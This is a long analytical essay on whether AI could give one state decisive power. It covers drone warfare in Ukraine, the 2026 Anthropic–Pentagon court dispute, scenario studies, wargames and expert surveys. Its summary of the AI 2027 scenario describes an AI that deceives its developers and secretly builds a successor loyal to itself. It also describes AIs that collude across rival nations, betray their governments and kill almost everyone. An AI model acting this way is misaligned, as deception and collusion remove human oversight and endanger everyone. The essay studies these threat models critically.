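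These totals cover all drones, and most have had no AI guidance. The ministry's figures give little sign that AI has greatly increased Russian losses. AI-guided strikes rose tenfold, but monthly casualties from drones rose only from almost 30,000 in January to 32,739 in September. AI-guided strikes may still be a small share of the total, or they may mostly hit vehicles. Russian soldiers have also become harder to hit in large numbers. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of people to a few.

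Drones have made it very dangerous for either army in Ukraine to gather troops for a large attack, which helps explain why the front moves slowly. But AI did not create the stalemate, because the front had already become largely static by 2023, before AI guidance was common. By contrast, the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, in which only one side was well equipped with drones, lasted 44 days.

### Jamming, cables and onboard guidance

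Each side in Ukraine has repeatedly found ways around the other's defences. After jamming became widespread, both tried to give their drones onboard AI. In 2024 and early 2025 they struggled to make it work, and even Russia's Lancet-3, one of its main attack drones, performed inconsistently. Both turned to a simpler solution, a drone that unrolls a fibre-optic cable behind it. The pilot's commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam.

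In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both sides in Ukraine still used only limited AI functions. But according to Trench Art, Ukrainian FPV drones began using AI targeting on a large scale that year, and fixed-wing drones that attack targets farther behind the front followed in 2026.

At short range, a control cable can often protect a drone from jamming as well as AI guidance can. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard had cables by September 2026, up from about a fifth. A cable limits a drone's range, so onboard AI guidance has a clearer advantage on longer flights.

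Russia has adapted too. Some Russian long-range drones now compare the ground below with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellite signals, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). From late 2025, Russia also improved its guided bombs without AI by making wider use of antennas that separate real satellite signals from jamming.

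UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* describes how journalists compared satellite images of two heavily bombed parts of the front. In 2025, Russian bombs hit the tree lines where Ukrainian troops shelter 1.3 times as often as random bombing would have. In 2026, they hit them about 2 to 3.5 times as often. The two areas differ, so better antennas may not explain the whole change.

When jamming fails, the defender has to shoot the weapon down. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia increased its attacks with jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed drones to intercept them. Ukraine's general staff claims that the country shoots down nearly 60 percent of jet-powered Geran-4 drones on average, and 80 percent in some attacks, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Fog and missile shortages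 lower these rates.

CSIS reports that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, while encryption makes its software much harder to copy. A lead in software may therefore last longer. But an opponent doesn't have to copy the software if a cable, a better antenna or a cheap interceptor does the same job. These alternatives make it harder to turn a lead in AI into a lasting military advantage, at least when the AI performs one narrow task.

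### Cheap weapons and large factories

Cheap drones have helped the weaker side survive. Ukraine began with civilian models that cost a few hundred dollars each, compared with tens of millions for a large American military drone. Serhii Skoryk, who works for a Ukrainian defence company, told IEEE Spectrum that Ukraine used drones to make up for having much less artillery than Russia. The software is also cheap. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers use open-source programs and train small models that run on inexpensive chips.

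But cheap weapons are useful mainly in very large numbers. Firsov says Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. The defence ministry's purchasing agency has received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky wants to raise the number of long-range drones sent against Russia from over 300 to 1,000 a day.

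Russia can also produce on this scale. Zelensky, whose country is at war with Russia, says Ukrainian intelligence obtained documents showing that Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle before they strike (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

China may hold the strongest position, even though it isn't fighting. It has banned sales of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine, so Ukrainian manufacturers have had to find other suppliers or build their own. A country that controls the supply of those parts could slow another country's war effort without having better AI.

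However, existing industrial strength doesn't automatically produce drones. The Pentagon has ordered 1,320 strike drones from a Ukrainian company, a number that Ukraine's planned FPV production would match in less than an hour and a half. Cheap AI weapons seem to help a weaker state avoid quick defeat. In a longer war, the advantage moves towards the side that can build the most and reliably get parts.

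### Who decides how military AI is used

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought in court over whether an AI company can limit what the military does with its product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means to enforce them. It couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off a model it had delivered.

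In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

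On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it.

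The Department based its formal designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that the Department had no evidence that Anthropic would commit it. She blocked the wider ban, but noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

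A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that this law doesn't require proof of bad intent. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the law did require bad intent.

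MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Department has stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

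So far, the government has more control than the company. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. A company with a large technical lead would be harder to replace. In April, weeks after calling Anthropic a security risk, the government was still discussing how to use its Mythos model. But a large lead would also give a government more reason to compel the company to cooperate.

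The appeals ruling could also affect one safeguard Forethought recommends against AI-enabled coups: training military AI to refuse illegal orders. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it considers operationally necessary. The Department asked only for lawful uses, which would exclude a coup, but a company that trains its AI to judge whether an order is legal may still worry about losing its contracts.

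### Small models and frontier AI

The AI in Ukrainian drones is very different from the systems people have in mind when they predict a sharp break. A small model that recognises vehicles can't invent a new weapon or plan a campaign. CSIS found that even swarms, in which drones coordinate and make decisions together, had reached only small-scale experiments.

The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) argues that more general AI may change warfare most, because it could speed up military science and improve strategy. OpenAI sells such AI, so it has an interest in this view. But Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary interviewed for the paper, thinks the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

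Ukraine's army has absorbed new technology unusually fast because its survival depends on it. It still has not won, which is direct evidence for intensification but only weak evidence against a sharp break, because Russia could understand and counter everything Ukraine's AI did. Israel had a far larger advantage over Hamas, but most of it came from aircraft and bombs Israel already had. No army in these wars is known to have had AI that could design weapons its opponent did not understand.

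## What scenario exercises and expert surveys add

Nobody has yet seen AI that could cause a sharp break, in war or anywhere else. Researchers therefore write scenarios, which work out what might follow from chosen assumptions; run wargames, in which teams of players make decisions and facilitators rule on the results; and survey experts about what they expect. These methods can show whether a scenario is internally consistent and what informed people believe, but they don't measure anything about future AI. If everyone involved shares a mistaken assumption, repeating the exercise won't reveal it.

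### Who holds power in AI 2027

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI progresses quickly and a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads. OpenBrain's AI automates coding in March 2027 and all AI research by August. Chinese spies steal one of its models, but DeepCent, China's leading company, is still two months behind in August. DeepCent has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent. American AI then speeds up research 25-fold and Chinese AI 10-fold, so OpenBrain makes as much progress in two months as DeepCent does in five.

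OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, development continues, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals. The successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. The United States and China build many robot factories and new weapons. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a joint system that is supposed to serve everyone, but the deal is a sham between the two AIs. In 2030 the joint system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The American lead gives no human lasting power, as the extinction doctrine predicts.

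In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down once researchers have proof of its deception. The president has the trailing American companies sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of world computing power to 50 percent. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, control the project. By April 2028 they have a superintelligence that obeys them. China's AI is secretly disloyal to China and makes a deal with the American one. Around 2030, China's AI helps bring down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under obvious American control.

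In the second ending, the United States gains AI supremacy because China has handed its security to an AI that betrays it, not because of a disarming strike. China's missiles and submarines never fail, but the betrayal makes them irrelevant. This avoids most of the obstacles to a counterforce strike, but it requires American developers to solve within months a problem that Chinese developers fail to solve. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its technical assumptions here are optimistic. If both countries' AIs were loyal, the United States would still have to overcome China's deterrent.

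The second ending leaves open who rules the United States. The committee lets all its members read one another's conversations with the AI, and it gives both parties the same AI help in the 2028 election. Later it must either surrender its power to Congress or use the AI to end democracy, and the scenario presents both as plausible. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, but the second ending leaves open whether power stays concentrated.

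Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Detail lets readers see where they disagree, but it also makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all 20 happening is about 12 percent.

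### How the authors graded their own forecast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the first year of the scenario with what happened and estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
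| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the forecasters combined the results. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern computing power, gives 75 percent. At 65 percent of the pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the forecasters put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

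The last row matters most for concentrated power, and it counts against the scenario. The same group's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. With three nearly equal companies, nobody would control the whole American lead unless the government merged them, as the president largely does in the slowdown ending. The other grades provide little evidence about supremacy, because in 2025 nobody in the scenario has yet turned AI into military power.

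The group's forecasts have also changed a great deal. During 2025 its members came to expect slower progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 he gave a 50 percent chance that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected such AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

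The reason for the update was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, at least at Anthropic. The update is a good reason to take fast research feedback seriously, but it isn't evidence about the later conditions for supremacy. The forecast may also change again, since it moved by more than a year in three months.

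### Slower and less centralised futures

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sorts five futures by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one actor or several control it, the two assumptions that matter most here. Each future has two endings.

In "Plateau", developers run out of good data, investors lose patience, and American and Chinese analysts conclude that AI won't bring a decisive military edge. In one ending, AI is cheap and modest, and almost anyone can use it. In the other, an American company releases a powerful model openly, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. Governments respond by banning the open release of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from the big AI companies, so serious misuse of widely available AI can lead back to concentrated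 power.

Events have already departed from this story. It has progress and investment stalling by late 2026, but neither had.

In the "Big AI" scenario, a few American firms dominate because they have the most computing power and the government restricts open models. In the darker ending, even governments can't challenge them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic so far suggests that a government can still challenge an AI firm, although in that case competitors were ready to replace Anthropic.

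*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a RAND paper, describes four scenarios that differ in who controls AI: continued leadership by American companies, a US government takeover of AI, a surprise Chinese breakthrough, and an international partnership of governments and firms. The researchers then asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticise the scenarios.

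The experts agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but thought it might be better at applying existing AI. The first judgement fits Epoch AI's index, where every leading model since then has been American. Pavel and colleagues were less accurate in describing computing power as widely available to companies large and small. The concentration of chips in a few American companies suggests otherwise, at least for the best models.

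*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Alex Amadori and colleagues, who also wrote about the three doctrines, models how states would act under different assumptions. If AI progress is rapid and no treaty stops it, they expect the superpowers to race for systems that would overwhelm everyone else. If such systems are feasible, they expect the race to end with one superpower dominant, a war started by a losing superpower to avoid defeat, or humans losing control of the AI. Smaller states can neither compete nor stop the race. The argument about rivals' choices is careful, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that such systems are feasible. If nuclear deterrence survived, a superpower could win the race without dominating its rivals.

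The table sorts these scenarios by what they take for granted and what they support with reasons.

| Scenario | Speed and control | Conditions assumed | Conditions argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fast; one American company, then AI | None for a human winner | Lead, widening, conversion; the leader then loses its position to AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Fast; one American committee | Failure of rivals' defences | Lead, widening, conversion, keeping the position |
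| CFG, "Plateau" | Slow; many developers | None; the lead does not widen | None |
| CFG, "Big AI" | Capable AI under human oversight; a few firms | Lead | Conversion into market power |
| RAND, US government takeover | Rapid; one government and its partners | Lead | None |
| RAND, Chinese surprise | Sudden; China | Lead | None; RAND's experts thought it unlikely |
| Amadori and colleagues | Rapid; competing superpowers | Lead, widening, conversion | Rivals lose or attack first, unless AI escapes control |

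No scenario in the table makes a full case for all five conditions. *AI 2027* comes closest. It estimates computing power and research speed in some detail, and supports rapid conversion with the examples of wartime factories and of car plants that produce their own weight in cars within a year. But its account of China's defeat rests on a plot twist. A defender of the scenario could reply that a much more capable AI would find some way to win, but whether it would is the point in dispute.

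A scenario may also describe what its writers want. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the *AI 2027* team, describes a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads its power widely. The scenario is a recommendation, so it should not count as evidence that the team now thinks supremacy is unlikely.

### What happens when people play it out

Wargames partly avoid the problem of a single author deciding how everyone behaves. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent in a game can surprise him with one. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises held while it was being written, so its account of how officials react partly reflects what players did.

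The longest record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams play governments and technology companies, choosing policies and research while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

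Several patterns recurred across the games. Races between teams made the world less stable, and companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a leader that can't protect its AI will lose its lead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

These patterns support the view that rivals would respond to a leader long before it became dominant. They also suggest that a government and its leading company may act as separate players, rather than as the single player assumed in simple game-theoretic models. But the 43 games are limited evidence about the real world, because the designers decide how fast AI improves and what it can do, which largely settles the first three conditions before play begins. The findings also come from facilitators'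 experience, and facilitators may give memorable games too much weight. Players risk nothing, so a person who would never order a real attack may order one in a game out of curiosity. Someone who knows the game is about AI risk may also cooperate because that seems to be the lesson.

### What AI researchers say they worry about

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey took place in October 2023, so the answers predate three years of rapid progress.

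Respondents rated how much concern various possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71 percent said the same of AI worsening economic inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately. Eighty-six percent said it of false information such as deepfakes.

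The surveyed researchers widely agree that AI could strengthen existing forms of power, which fits the intensification view. Their agreement is weak evidence about supremacy, because a ruler who controls his own population may be no stronger abroad. "Concern" also combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so a researcher who gives world domination a 1 percent chance could be extremely concerned about it.

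About 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted replied. People who worry about AI, or people who find such worries irritating, may have been more willing to answer. The respondents all know how to build or study AI, but few are experts on coups, armies or nuclear strategy.

The surveyed experts' answers depended heavily on wording. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. A question about "dominance" or "seizing power", which people define in many ways, could produce even larger differences.

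### Probabilities that measure something else

The best-known forecasts of AI disaster define disaster by the number of deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12 percent among domain experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. This definition excludes a bloodless takeover like the one in the slowdown ending, but includes disasters that leave nobody in charge.

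Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett addressed the subject more directly in a 2021 survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimate how likely different causes were, including deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. Their estimates are also conditional on a catastrophe, and misuse covers much more than a seizure of power.

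An informative question would name the actor, the date and the test of success, so that forecasters who disagree at least know they are discussing the same event. One example is "Before 2040, will a group use AI to take unconstitutional control of a G20 country and hold it for a year?" A question about global dominance would need a different test, such as whether all other nuclear powers had accepted one state's orders on their own defence.

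### What national-security leaders told OpenAI

For OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, science and economics. The 18 interviewees they thanked by name include the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and RAND's president, Jason Matheny.

None of the interviewees claimed to be able to predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, described officials faced with claims both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Many stressed adoption and worried about authoritarian surveillance, faster decisions in a crisis and wars that seem free of risk. These concerns mostly fit intensification.

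Pruet and colleagues illustrate what planners could face in a sharp break. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the field would have made a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. This example is hypothetical and isn't an interviewee's estimate. They also warn that uncertainty may have produced a false stability, in which governments put off expensive preparations because nobody can tell whether the preparations are necessary.

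OpenAI chose the 18 interviewees and the quotations, and it sells AI to governments. The paper's main recommendation, that AI companies help governments understand the technology, would give companies like OpenAI more influence. One interviewee is OpenAI's chief economist, and all 18 have made their careers at American institutions. The interviewees also include Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation explains why adoption is hard, so the interviews partly repeat arguments that he and others had already published. The interviewees' admission of uncertainty is more persuasive, because it does little to sell AI.

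### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts 8.6 percent, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But in a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached only 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

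Long-term expectations about AI also influence short-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. But someone can expect excellent scores and still doubt that they mean much.

Political forecasts have a worse record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the predictions of 284 political experts for almost two decades and found that, on average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. Predicting AI supremacy requires forecasting both technology and politics, decades before any comparable case has occurred.

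In his 2021 scenario for the following five years, Kokotajlo was better at predicting what AI would be able to do than what people would manage to do with it. He anticipated the rise of chatbots, AI that reasons step by step, and American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not materialised.
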